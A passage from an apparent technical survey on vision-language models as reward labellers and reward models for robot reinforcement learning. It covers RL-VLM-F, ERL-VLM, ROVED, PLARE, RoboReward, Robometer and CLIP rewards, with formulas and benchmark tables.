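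Other baselines rewarded the agent for the similarity between the image and the task description, measured by models such as CLIP. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the CLIP reward and a similar one solved only CartPole. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* reports higher success in later runs of CLIP and of RoboCLIP, which compares whole videos with the text. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained policies on a fixed dataset for four robot tasks, and the CLIP reward averaged 59.5% success against 61.7% for RL-VLM-F. But about half the episodes in that dataset were already successful, and simply copying it gave 51.9%, so even a poor reward could yield a fairly high success rate. On a real robot, their CLIP reward failed completely,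 while RL-VLM-F produced working policies.

A rerun from August 2026 shows how much the results depend on the task. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* used a much newer annotator, GPT-5.6 Luna, but only 728 comparisons per run. It also tested a single query per pair, and rankings of four images at a time. To fit a reward to a ranking, the researchers used the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best image of the four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. For images ranked from 1 to $K$,

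$$P(1\succ 2\succ\dots\succ K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(j)}} .$$

With two images this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The table gives the final success rates, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Opening a drawer | Closing a door | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| One query per pair | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of four images | 86% | 48% | 41% |
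| Oracle | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The oracle closed the door in every run, so the training algorithm could learn the task. The VLM labels were either too poor or too few. The differences between the three VLM methods are small compared with the variation between runs, where standard errors reached 20 points. The results show no sign that the separate analysis query still helps, possibly because newer models need less prompting to analyze images carefully. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policy in preliminary tests.

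### Why near-ties are noisy

Wang and colleagues also measured how label accuracy varies with the difference in true progress between the two images in a pair, such as how much further the drawer is open in one than in the other. They sorted the pairs into ten groups by this difference. As the difference grew, the share of correct labels rose, and the shares of wrong labels and "no difference" answers fell. The trend was clearest for CartPole, Open Drawer and Soccer. Across all pairs, correct labels outnumbered wrong ones on every task.

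A simple model shows why. Suppose the annotator estimates the progress in each image with a random error of standard deviation $\sigma$ and picks the image with the higher estimate. If the true difference is $\Delta$, it picks correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let progress run from 0 to 1 and let $\sigma$ be 0.1, an invented figure. Then the label is correct 98% of the time when the images differ by 0.3, 76% when they differ by 0.1, and 56% when they differ by 0.02. The annotator's eyesight is the same in all three cases, but a small difference disappears in the error.

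A single error of this kind does little damage. The Bradley–Terry model already assumes that close items win against each other about equally often, and confusing two nearly equal images shifts the reward only slightly. But such errors are common when few of the stored images show the drawer open, because most random pairs then show it closed in both. The VLM should answer "no difference" to these pairs, but *DAPPER* (2025) reports that VLMs tend to be overconfident when they choose between two behaviours. Each unjustified choice trains the reward model to treat some irrelevant detail, such as the position of a shadow, as progress. These errors cancel out over many pairs if the choices are random, but not if the VLM consistently favours one detail.

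Luu and colleagues give figures for whole datasets. They showed Gemini three frames from each clip in pairs of short clips and compared its answers with the true preferences.

| Task | "Equal" answers | Correct preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 3% | 70% |
| Sweep Into | 11% | 69% |
| Plate Slide | 36% | 81% |
| Door Open | 10% | 70% |

Gemini was most accurate on the task where it most often declined to choose. This would be expected if declining removes the hardest pairs, but with only four tasks it may be a coincidence. Leaving out the "equal" answers raised the success of the trained policies on all four tasks by 1.4 to 5.2 points, though most of these gains are smaller than the variation between runs.

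All such accuracy figures depend on the reference being right. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had language models judge descriptions of a simulated spacecraft's landing attempts. When one craft had crashed and the other hadn't, the judges' rankings agreed with the environment's reward every time. When one craft had come to rest and the other had run out of time, they agreed only 62–66% of the time. In those cases, the judges' choice was reasonable given the stated goal. The hand-written reward contained details that the goal didn't mention, like the reward for grasping in Sweep Into.

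### Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

Wang and colleagues chose comparisons because they expected raw scores to be noisy and inconsistent. Later evidence about single judgements supports their choice. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* found that two language models ordered outcomes more accurately by comparing them than by scoring each one separately, and that the advantage was larger for the stronger model. That model's scores clustered at the ends of the scale, with 274 descriptions at 0 and 731 at 9, so half of the pairs taken from the same stage of training were tied. When the same model ranked the outcomes directly, under 3% were ties. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports that pairwise judgements of robot videos also match human judgements better than ratings do, and that the same judge's ratings and comparisons frequently contradict each other.

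*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* nevertheless obtained better policies from ratings. Its method, ERL-VLM, asks Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate images or short segments as, for example, bad, average or good. The researchers argue that a comparison uses twice as many images as a rating to convey only one choice, and that pairs of images of similar quality are wasted. If the drawer is closed in both images, RL-VLM-F discards the pair, whereas two ratings would record that both states are bad.

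On seven tasks or groups of tasks, three with a simulated robot arm and four in a household simulator, ERL-VLM had the highest success on six. RL-VLM-F, given the same number of queries, did about as well on opening a drawer but worse on the others, especially the household tasks. For picking up and putting down objects, ERL-VLM also did better than training on the simulator's own sparse reward. On a real robot arm, a policy trained on the fitted reward opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% for one trained on a sparse reward and 23% for one that copied demonstrations.

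Ratings needed two remedies to get this far. One keeps the many early "bad" ratings from swamping the rest, by balancing the training batches, as described earlier, and giving rare ratings more weight. The other deals with wrong labels by replacing the cross-entropy loss with the mean absolute error. If the reward model gives the annotator's label a probability $p$, the two losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}=-\ln p,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{MAE}}=2(1-p).$$

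As $p$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the cross-entropy doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, but the absolute error rises only from 1.8 to 1.98. With absolute error, distorting the reward to fit a label that contradicts all the others therefore reduces the loss very little. This change brought the largest improvement. Label smoothing, which assumes that a fixed share of the labels is wrong, did not help.

The scoring baseline that lost to comparisons in 2024 had none of these remedies. On the drawer task, it collapsed to 0 in much the same way as unbalanced ratings collapse to "bad". Comparisons don't need the remedies, because every usable pair has a winner and a loser. Wang and colleagues therefore showed that comparisons beat scores fitted in the simplest way, but not that comparisons are the better kind of label.

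ERL-VLM's better results don't isolate the effect of using ratings either. In the household simulator, its prompt has the model rate every step in a segment, so one query returns several labels, while a comparison returns one. The prompt's definition of "average" also includes steps that are critical for the goal, such as the target object coming into view, which amounts to a hand-written reward for an intermediate step. The difference in loss functions may matter less than it seems, since *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* tried the absolute error with pairwise preferences and found no improvement.

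The two sets of results are compatible. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* measured how well judgements order outcomes, and scores that cluster at 0 and 9 order them poorly. Such scores can still separate success from failure, which may be enough to train a policy. Comparisons seem preferable when small differences matter and the annotator can see them. Two or three well-defined ratings are probably better when there are few queries and the stages of a task are easy to recognise.

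### Passing on the doubtful pairs

Besides changing the type of label, another way to deal with noise is to send the hard pairs to a more reliable annotator, as Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) did with PrefVLM in *Preference VLM*. Its first annotator is LIV, a small model that measures the similarity between an image and a text. PrefVLM adds up the similarities over each 50-step segment and labels the segment with the higher total as preferred.

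The reward model then serves as a check on these labels. For each pair, PrefVLM computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label and the reward model's prediction, which for a definite label is $-\ln p$, with $p$ again the probability that the reward model gives to the label. It sorts the pairs into three groups:

- If the divergence is low, the label stands.
- If it is very high, PrefVLM reverses the label.
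- In between, a person labels some of the pairs, up to a fixed budget.

The person's answers also train small extra layers on top of LIV, so the model's labels improve during training. The same layers learn to predict the robot's action from two successive images, which keeps them useful as the policy changes.

On five robot-arm tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched PEBBLE with 2,000. When LIV had already adapted to a related task, such as closing a window before opening one, 500 were enough. Without any human labels, the filter failed. A reward model trained on bad labels is poor at detecting them, and reversing the labels that conflict with its predictions can make the problem worse.

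Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, extended the tests to eight tasks and called the method ROVED. It is nearly the same as the earlier method, but the more reliable annotator may now be a person or a large VLM. ROVED reverses a label only when the divergence exceeds $3\ln 10$, which means the reward model gives the label a probability below one in a thousand. ROVED matched PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer labels from the reliable annotator, with the largest reduction on opening a drawer. With an embedding model adapted on a related task, the reduction was 75% to 90%.

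With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the reliable annotator, ROVED did at least as well as RL-VLM-F with 10,000 comparisons instead of 20,000. Gemini took about five seconds per query and the embedding model took less than 0.009 seconds per label, so halving the Gemini queries saves about 14 hours if they run one after another.

Sending the uncertain pairs worked better than sending random ones. This seems to conflict with SPEAR, where choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty alone helped little. The results probably differ because the annotators do. Many uncertain pairs are near-ties, which a person watching two 50-step segments can often still rank but a VLM comparing two similar images often can't. ROVED's approach should therefore help most when its second annotator doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

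### PLARE: preferences without a reward model

Luu and colleagues' method, PLARE, does not use a reward model. They argue that a reward model's errors pass into the estimate of future reward and from there into the policy. Instead, PLARE has Gemini compare pairs of short clips from a fixed dataset of robot episodes, then trains the policy directly on those preferences using an existing technique, contrastive preference learning.

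The technique keeps the form of the Bradley–Terry model but replaces the reward of a clip with a score based on the policy $\pi$. Leaving out a constant that changes the weight of the losing clip, the score is

$$s=\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(u_t\mid x_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the action the robot took in state $x_t$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. A clip scores highly if the policy would probably have taken the same actions. Training therefore makes the actions in preferred clips more likely relative to those in rejected clips, with ordinary supervised learning.

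Luu and colleagues tested PLARE on four simulated tasks, with 2,500 episodes per task and 10,000 comparisons, which Gemini took about ten hours to label. PLARE averaged 70.0% success, and RL-VLM-F averaged 61.7% with the same preferences. With true preferences instead of Gemini's, PLARE reached 78.3%, so better labels could add about as much as removing the reward model did. Part of PLARE's lead came from tuning dropout, a method of reducing overfitting, separately for each task. With one setting for all four, its average would have been 68.7%. PLARE trained in 0.4 hours, compared with 1.3 for RL-VLM-F.

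The comparison also favours PLARE because Wang and colleagues designed RL-VLM-F for an agent that keeps collecting new experience. A reward model can score states that no earlier episode reached, and a new policy can train on its rewards. With PLARE, the policy only learns which recorded actions to imitate. If no episode in the dataset shows a drawer opening, choosing between clips will do little to teach the robot to open one.

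### What a single image can't show

RL-VLM-F requires a single image to show how well the task is going. An image can show whether a drawer is open, but it may not be enough when the object is moving, because a pole falling past the vertical looks the same as a balanced one. The method still works on CartPole because only a policy that keeps the pole up collects the reward for an upright pole at every step.

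Missing history is a more serious problem. One of ERL-VLM's household tasks is to put an egg in the fridge, close the door, wait, take the egg out and close the door again. The agent holds an egg in front of a closed fridge at both the start and the end, so comparing those two images can't show which egg is cold, and a reward fitted to single images would have to treat both moments alike. ERL-VLM therefore gave its annotator a sequence of images together with the actions between them. *VLM-AR3L* similarly reports that, on tasks that pass through the same states repeatedly, rewards based on comparing observations were more robust than rewards for an observation by itself.

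An image of the result also does not show how the robot got there. *Pass Water* forbids spilling, and spilled drops may remain visible, but the final image does not show whether a robot hit something on the way to a drawer. *VARP* (2025) draws the robot's path onto the last image. This reduced the number of wrong preferences however much the two trajectories differed, and it helped the VLM take safety and efficiency into account.

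A camera view can hide details the VLM needs to judge the task. From one fixed camera, a gripper in front of a handle can look as if it is holding it. Wang and colleagues and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* both made the robot transparent, which removes the gripper from view. This works when only the object's position matters, but it makes a firm grip hard to distinguish from a near miss. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, the researchers had to try several camera positions to find tasks that worked, and the VLMs struggled most with grasping.

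## RoboReward and Robometer: reward models for many robot tasks

Every reward model described so far serves a single game or robot task. RL-VLM-F, for example, needs new comparisons and a new network for every task. *RoboReward*, from January 2026, and *Robometer*, from March 2026, present reward models meant for many tasks and robots. Both models take a video and a written instruction and return a score, so a new task requires only a new instruction.

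RoboReward and Robometer both fine-tune the open model Qwen3-VL on large collections of robot video. Their models have 4 or 8 billion parameters and are far slower than the small networks in Motif and SENSEI. Their speed matters less on a real robot, where a training run lasts thousands of steps instead of billions.

### Turning successes into failures

Most large collections of robot video consist of demonstrations. Open X-Embodiment, the main source for RoboReward, contains about a million of them from 22 kinds of robot. People recorded them for policies to imitate, so the robot nearly always succeeds. A reward model trained only on successes can fit its data perfectly by giving every video the highest score. Such a model would be useless for training a policy, because a policy in training mostly fails.

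RoboReward took up to 1,200 episodes from each dataset in the collection and gave each one the top score of 5. It then made failure examples from the same videos in two ways.

- They replaced the instruction with one that the robot had not carried out, or not fully. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans how a task could fall short of it by different amounts. A small text model, Qwen3 4B, writes one instruction for each score from 1 to 4. GPT-5 mini then checks the set and rejects it if the scores are inconsistent.
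- They cut the video off at an early, middle or late point and kept the instruction. GPT-5 mini checks these scores too.

The score depends only on the scene at the end of the video. A 1 means nothing relevant has changed, and a 2 means a small but insufficient change. A 3 means good progress, but with a major requirement or several requirements unmet. A 4 means one minor requirement is unmet, and a 5 means the task is complete.

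The instructions about the shelf and about cleaning the pot come from an example in *RoboReward*, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on a stove. The other rows and the exact intermediate scores are invented to fill out the scale.

| Video | Instruction | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Place the pepper in the pot | 5 |
| Complete | Place the pepper in the pot with its stem pointing up | 4 |
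| Complete | Place the pepper in the shelf | 3 |
| Ends just after the robot lifts the pepper | Place the pepper in the pot | 2 |
| Complete | Clean the pot on the stove | 1 |

Because the complete video has four different labels, the model can't get them right just by recognising smooth, competent movement. It has to compare the final scene with the instruction. The label for the shelf is debatable, though, because it gives partial credit for handling the right object, even though a pepper in a pot is no closer to the shelf than before. A policy trained on such labels could get a middling reward by putting the pepper anywhere.

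These artificial failures also look different from most real ones. They show a capable robot that stopped early or did a different task, whereas a policy in training may let its gripper slip off a handle. To include real failures, the researchers added RoboArena, a set of policy evaluations in which people scored each attempt from 0 to 100. It supplied 7,337 of the 45,072 training examples, or about 16%.

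### What an error of 0.665 means

The researchers kept 2,831 further examples as a benchmark, with task descriptions that don't appear in the training data. They tested 22 models on it, including their own two, and measured the mean absolute error

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert \hat r_i-r_i\rvert ,$$

where $r_i$ is the correct score for episode $i$ and $\hat r_i$ is the model's score. The table gives some of the results.

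| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.902 | 0.936 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

An average error of 0.665 could mean that two thirds of the scores are off by one level, or that one in six is off by the full four levels, such as a 5 for a complete failure, with the remaining scores exact in either case. The second case would be much worse for training a policy, but the average is the same.

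If all five labels were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2, and answering at random would give 1.6. The weakest model was therefore about as good as random guessing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's error was only a quarter lower than that from always answering 3. The general-purpose models in the test all date from 2025, so the ranking doesn't show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

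RoboReward 8B's lead over GPT-5 mini is also less clear than the ranking suggests. GPT-5 mini had the lower error on 12 of the 23 subsets. The overall error is the unweighted average across subsets, although one has 1,000 episodes and another has 19. Weighting every episode equally would increase RoboReward 8B's lead from 0.03 to about 0.06.

GPT-5 mini may also have had an advantage, because it had helped to make and check the artificial failures. A person then reviewed each test example, and the researchers discarded those the person rejected, but the reviewer saw GPT-5 mini's reasoning. On RoboArena, where people had assigned the scores, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the off-the-shelf Qwen3-VL 8B. On the other subsets it did much better, with an average error of 0.683 compared with 0.894. Part of its high rank may therefore come from agreement with its own earlier judgements. The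 same could apply to RoboReward 8B, which learned from those judgements. Its training reduced Qwen3-VL's error by 26% on the other subsets but by only 9% on RoboArena.

The training data made a large difference to the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL 4B as released) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and unaltered demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
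| The same, plus rewritten instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus rewritten instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without artificial failures made the model considerably worse than it was before training. Adding failures made by rewriting instructions recovered most of the loss, but the model improved overall only when failures made by shortening videos were added too. Some of this gain comes from the match between training and test data, since the benchmark contains artificial failures made in the same way. On RoboArena, the artificial failures made almost no difference.

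Even the best model, RoboReward 8B, was unreliable on unfamiliar scenes. Its error ranged from 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place tasks to 1.39 on a two-armed robot handling a towel. On a set of table-setting and coffee-making tasks, training increased the error from 0.70 to 1.20.

### RoboReward on a real robot

To test whether the scores were good enough for training, the researchers used a small robot arm and a policy already trained on demonstrations. The training algorithm, DSRL, leaves that policy unchanged and learns to choose the random noise from which it generates movements. Training lasted 6,000 steps, or at least 85 episodes. The robot received a reward only at the end of each episode. A person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the two models gave scores from 1 to 5. The table shows success rates over 20 attempts.

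| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Training with RoboReward 8B's rewards produced most of the improvement that a person's rewards did, without anyone having to judge the episodes. Each result comes from 20 attempts, so the two-attempt difference between them on the drawer task may be chance. RoboReward 8B's advantage over Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model Google DeepMind built for robotics, is larger and appears on both tasks.

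Some of Gemini's mistakes were simple. It gave a 5 to an episode that ended with the gripper down beside the handle of a closed drawer, and another 5 when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel. It gave a 2 to an episode in which the drawer was open. When the researchers asked it to describe the closed-drawer video, the model correctly listed the objects on the table, but then said the gripper grasped the handle and pulled. It had apparently described how such a video usually ends. This kind of error is particularly harmful in a reward, because a policy in training produces many episodes that begin like a success but end differently.

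### Why comparisons let Robometer use failed attempts

RoboReward scores an episode once it has ended. Robometer scores every frame, so the policy can get feedback while it is still working on the task. This requires a progress label for each frame. For a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, *Robometer* simply uses elapsed time:

$$p_t=\frac{t}{T}.$$

Frame 4 of 8 gets 0.5, and the last frame gets 1. People often leave the recording running after the task is done, so the researchers watched ten videos from each source, marked where the task ended and adjusted the labels.

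The formula doesn't work for failures. Suppose a robot carries a marker towards a pen holder and drops it on the way. Progress rises and then falls, and it is hard to put a number on either change. But it is easy to tell that an attempt that leaves the marker in the holder is better. Robometer therefore learns from pairs of videos as well as from progress labels. It uses three kinds of pairs:

- a success and a failure at the same task, or two attempts of which one got further
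- two videos of different tasks with the instruction for one of them, where the other video also gets a progress of 0
- a demonstration and a copy in which part of it runs backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work

None of these pairs needs a new human judgement. Recordings that end at unpredictable times would make the progress labels inaccurate, but they can still be used in comparisons. The researchers used more than 100,000 videos of a two-armed mobile robot only for comparisons.

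Robometer predicts progress at each frame, the probability that the task is complete, and which of two videos is better. Training minimises the sum of the losses for these three predictions. Each video is reduced to eight frames so that the model can't use length as a clue to quality.

Robometer processes both videos together and predicts which is better, whereas the Bradley–Terry method first gives each video a score. Predicting the winner directly worked better than Bradley–Terry in the researchers' test, possibly because the network can use differences between the videos instead of having to evaluate each one alone. During policy training there is only one video, so the reward comes from the progress output. The comparisons affect this reward only indirectly, by changing the network that all three outputs share.

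### A million videos and what they contributed

The dataset, RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 videos with instructions, from 21 kinds of robot and from people. Some recordings are split into parts that count as separate videos. For one robot, 34,098 long recordings yielded 216,911 entries. About 140,000 videos (13%) come from sources that mix successes and failures, and nearly three quarters of those are from simulators, so real-world failures are scarce.

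The researchers tested the model on new videos from three universities, with robots and scenes that were mostly absent from the training data. Value-order correlation measures how steadily predicted progress rises with time in a successful video. Kendall's tau measures how well the final scores rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0 means that the order is no better than chance.

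| Training | Correlation with time | Kendall's tau | Score gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Plus comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Plus failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The model trained only on progress labels tracked progress in successful videos almost perfectly, yet its final scores for successes and failures differed by only 0.08 on average. It had probably learned how a demonstration looks as it proceeds, and a failure can look much the same. The correlation with time does not detect this weakness because it uses only successful videos.

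Most of the improvement came from comparisons that didn't involve real failures. In a separate test, the researchers removed one kind of pair at a time. Tau fell from 0.64 to 0.48 without the reversed videos, but only to 0.59 without the pairs that included failed or mediocre attempts. Showing the model that progress can go backwards seems to matter more than showing it failed attempts.

On the same videos, RoboReward 8B reached a tau of 0.47 and RoboReward 4B reached 0.50. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers ran both models on each frame separately, although the models were trained to judge whole episodes. Robometer still reached 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data. On RoboReward's own benchmark, a version of Robometer trained on that data had an error of 0.75, which is better than RoboReward 4B, a model of the same size, but worse than RoboReward 8B. Comparing whole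 videos was also far more accurate than comparing final images, as RL-VLM-F does (83% against 56% correct on attempts of different quality).

### Training policies with Robometer

In the main real-robot experiment, DSRL again adjusted an existing policy. Training lasted 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes. The reward model also determined when the task was complete and the episode should end, so people only had to put the objects back.

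| Task | Before training | RoboReward 4B | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a bowl from a rack to the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Put corn in a pot, then put the lid on | 20% | 20% | 70% |

RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. This rewarded the wrong action and ended the episode before the robot could do the right one. On the two-stage task, the same mistake could also start the lid stage before the corn was in the pot. The results therefore measure both reward quality and success detection, for which Robometer has a separate output.

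The researchers also trained policies in simulation with the three versions of the reward model from the ablation, refitted to simulator data. The policies learned fastest with the full version, two to four times faster than with a reward for success alone. A policy can eventually learn both of the tasks they chose from the success reward, so this result doesn't show that Robometer makes harder tasks possible.

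Robometer was also used to select clips from a collection of unlabelled recordings of two-armed robot play. Policies trained on those clips succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as policies trained on clips chosen by the best alternative method. The researchers point out that a camera can't show contact forces or whether a grip is firm, so the reward misses such problems until something visibly goes wrong. Predicted progress also depends on the wording of the instruction. On a long coffee-making task, it stalled with a short instruction but rose steadily when the instruction described the steps.

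### Where the labels come from

In Motif and SENSEI, all the labels came from a language model or VLM. RoboReward and Robometer rely on several sources.

| Source of the label | RoboReward | Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Every complete demonstration gets a 5 | Every demonstration ends at a progress of 1 |
| Time | Shortened videos, with scores checked by a model | Progress of each frame, reversed videos |
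| Another model | Rewritten instructions and the checks on them | Success labels in some sources, and RoboReward's training data |
| People | RoboArena scores, final check of the benchmark | RoboArena scores, end points for each source |

RoboReward still largely distills labels from GPT-5 mini, its annotator. Robometer depends much less on labels from another model. Its VLM serves mainly as the starting point for training, but it is essential in that role. When a 500-million-parameter network was trained without it on the same kinds of labels, tau fell to 0.01.

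The assumption that time measures progress causes trouble when a robot gets stuck. If a demonstration lasts eight frames and the robot spends frames 3 to 6 trying to grasp a cup, the label rises from 0.375 to 0.75 during those failed attempts. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ProcVLM*, built a reward model on a different kind of label. Large VLMs divided about 400,000 recordings into subtasks, such as reaching, grasping and placing. Each subtask then got a share of the total progress in proportion to

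$$w_k=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{K d_k}{T},\,0.75,\,1.25\right),$$

where $d_k$ is the duration of subtask $k$, $K$ is the number of subtasks, and the clip function keeps the result between 0.75 and 1.25. For example, if three subtasks take 20, 60 and 20 steps, the values are 0.75, 1.25 and 0.75. The slow subtask accounts for 45% of the progress instead of 60%. Within a subtask, progress rises with the amount of visible change from frame to frame, so it hardly moves while the robot stands still.

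This corrects for idle time better than for repeated failure. If a gripper closes on empty air five times, the image changes each time, so the label would still rise, though less than a label based on elapsed time. The method also depends on the VLM identifying subtask boundaries correctly, a weakness that Feng and colleagues acknowledge.

### Outside tests of Robometer

Feng and colleagues tested several reward models on tasks from RoboTwin, a simulator they had left out of their training data. The correlation with the correct order of progress within a video was 0.73 for ProcVLM, 0.72 for RoboDopamine (another reward model for robots), and 0.53 for Robometer. Robometer's correlation was 0.94 in its own tests, but Feng and colleagues used their own benchmark and gave the models short groups of frames in shuffled order. Robometer is designed to take a video from the first frame up to the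 present one.

On real-robot videos from RoboFAC, a dataset of robot failures, both models ordered frames poorly at first, with scores of 0.41 for Robometer and 0.49 for ProcVLM. After one successful demonstration per task, ProcVLM rose to 0.91 while Robometer didn't change. Robometer reached 0.88 in its own paper after training on about 11,000 RoboFAC recordings, including simulated ones, so it can adapt to this dataset but seems to need far more than one example. Before the demonstrations, Robometer had a smaller error on failed videos than ProcVLM, 0.12 against 0.20, which fits Robometer's emphasis on telling good attempts from bad ones.

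*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared Robometer's success detector with ordinary Qwen3-VL in the LIBERO simulator, using about 10,000 episodes from each of four groups of tasks. It measured precision, the share of reported successes that were real, and recall, the share of real successes that the model found. Both models did well on tasks with new objects, where Robometer reached 94% precision and 95% recall. On tasks with new goals, Robometer had only 28% precision and 9% recall. Qwen3-VL also did poorly on those tasks but was clearly better, with 61% precision and 25% recall.

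Robometer missed successes and reported false ones even though its training data included demonstrations and failures from LIBERO, some from tasks in the group with new goals. The researchers required a success probability of at least 0.85, whereas Robometer's own real-robot runs used 0.6. The stricter threshold may explain some of the missed successes, but it should have reduced the false ones.

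### Why low error offline doesn't guarantee a good reward

*RoboReward* reports a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained with it in simulation. The experiment compared the untrained VLM with versions of it saved at different stages of training, so some models were much worse than others. A large improvement in accuracy probably helps, but the correlation is a weaker guide for choosing between two fairly good models, because the kind of error then matters more than the average error.

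A reward model with a lower error on a fixed benchmark can still be worse for training. In an invented example, a policy learning to open a drawer fails in nine out of ten episodes, and two reward models score it. Model A gives every failure a 2 instead of a 1 and scores every success correctly, so its mean absolute error is 0.9. Model B's only mistake is to give a 5 instead of a 1 when the gripper rests against the handle of the closed drawer. This happens in 5% of episodes, so its error is only 0.2. But A always rewards opening the drawer more than failing, whereas B gives the same reward for resting against the handle, which is easier to learn. If training makes the policy do this in half its episodes, B's error rises to 2.0. A fixed benchmark doesn't capture this increase, because its episodes don't change in response to the reward.

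Experiments by Wang and colleagues show that the two kinds of result can be only loosely connected. They trained policies on video generated by a world model and then tested the policies in the simulator. The world model had no training data from the four groups of tasks. The table gives success rates before training and after training with each reward.

| Tasks with | Before training | Qwen3-VL | Robometer |
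|---|---|---|---|
| New arrangements | 54.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| New objects | 46.4% | 46.0% | 50.0% |
| New goals | 52.2% | 56.8% | 61.8% |
| Long sequences | 20.2% | 30.8% | 22.0% |

On the tasks with new goals, Robometer was a much worse detector than Qwen3-VL in the offline test, which would have predicted a clear win for Qwen3-VL. But Robometer produced the better policy. With a slightly better world model, the order reversed, and the Qwen3-VL policy scored 58.2% while the Robometer policy scored 53.2%. Differences of five points are only modestly larger than the chance variation in 500 test episodes, so neither reward is clearly better here.

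On the tasks with new objects, both detectors were accurate, but neither policy improved much. The world model predicted these objects badly, so the detectors were judging videos of things that wouldn't have happened. When the researchers added ten demonstrations to the world model's training data and left the detectors unchanged, the gains rose to 10 points with Qwen3-VL and 18 with Robometer.

Feng and colleagues found a similar result for progress within a video when they trained on RoboTwin. RoboDopamine had ordered frames much better than Robometer in their offline test, but it brought almost no improvement on the harder of two tasks, moving a can next to a pot. Robometer came second to ProcVLM on that task. On the easier task, RoboDopamine finished slightly ahead of both. Feng and colleagues had first adapted each reward model to the tasks with different amounts of data, which may have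 changed the ranking.

Training with a reward model can also make a policy worse. Wang and colleagues trained a small success classifier on ten demonstrations per group of tasks, using early parts of the videos and parts from other tasks as examples of failure. When policies were trained with this classifier, their average success rate fell from 43.4% to 31.7%. RoboReward creates its failure examples in much the same way, but it uses far more data and starts from a large VLM.

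Their most useful safeguard checks successes during training. Whenever Qwen3-VL labels an episode a success, the world model generates it again from the same actions but with different random noise. If the second video looks like a failure, the policy doesn't learn from that episode. This raised the average success rate from 49.4% to 52.3%, with the largest gain on long sequences, where errors in the generated video have more time to build up. The check catches successes that depend on chance in the generated video, but the false reward remains if Qwen3-VL wrongly labels both videos successes.

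## Demo2Reward and VLMeg: the model's verdict as the reward

A vision-language model can also supply the reward directly, which saves the work of training a separate reward model on its labels. The researchers describe the task in words, a frozen model (one whose weights stay fixed) evaluates what the agent has done, and the agent trains on the output. But every mistake the model makes then reaches the agent, whereas fitting a reward model to many labels would average out some of the random ones.

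### Similarity to a sentence

Two studies from 2023 used CLIP, which consists of one network for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a vector, and training makes the vectors of an image and its caption point in similar directions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as the reward:

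$$R(o)=\frac{f(o)\cdot g(\ell)}{\lVert f(o)\rVert\,\lVert g(\ell)\rVert},$$

where $f(o)$ is the vector for the current image and $g(\ell)$ is the vector for the task description. With descriptions such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", a simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg.

The method depended heavily on how the simulator looked. With the original graphics, the humanoid knelt successfully in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%. Only the largest of the four CLIP models tested produced any successful kneeling.

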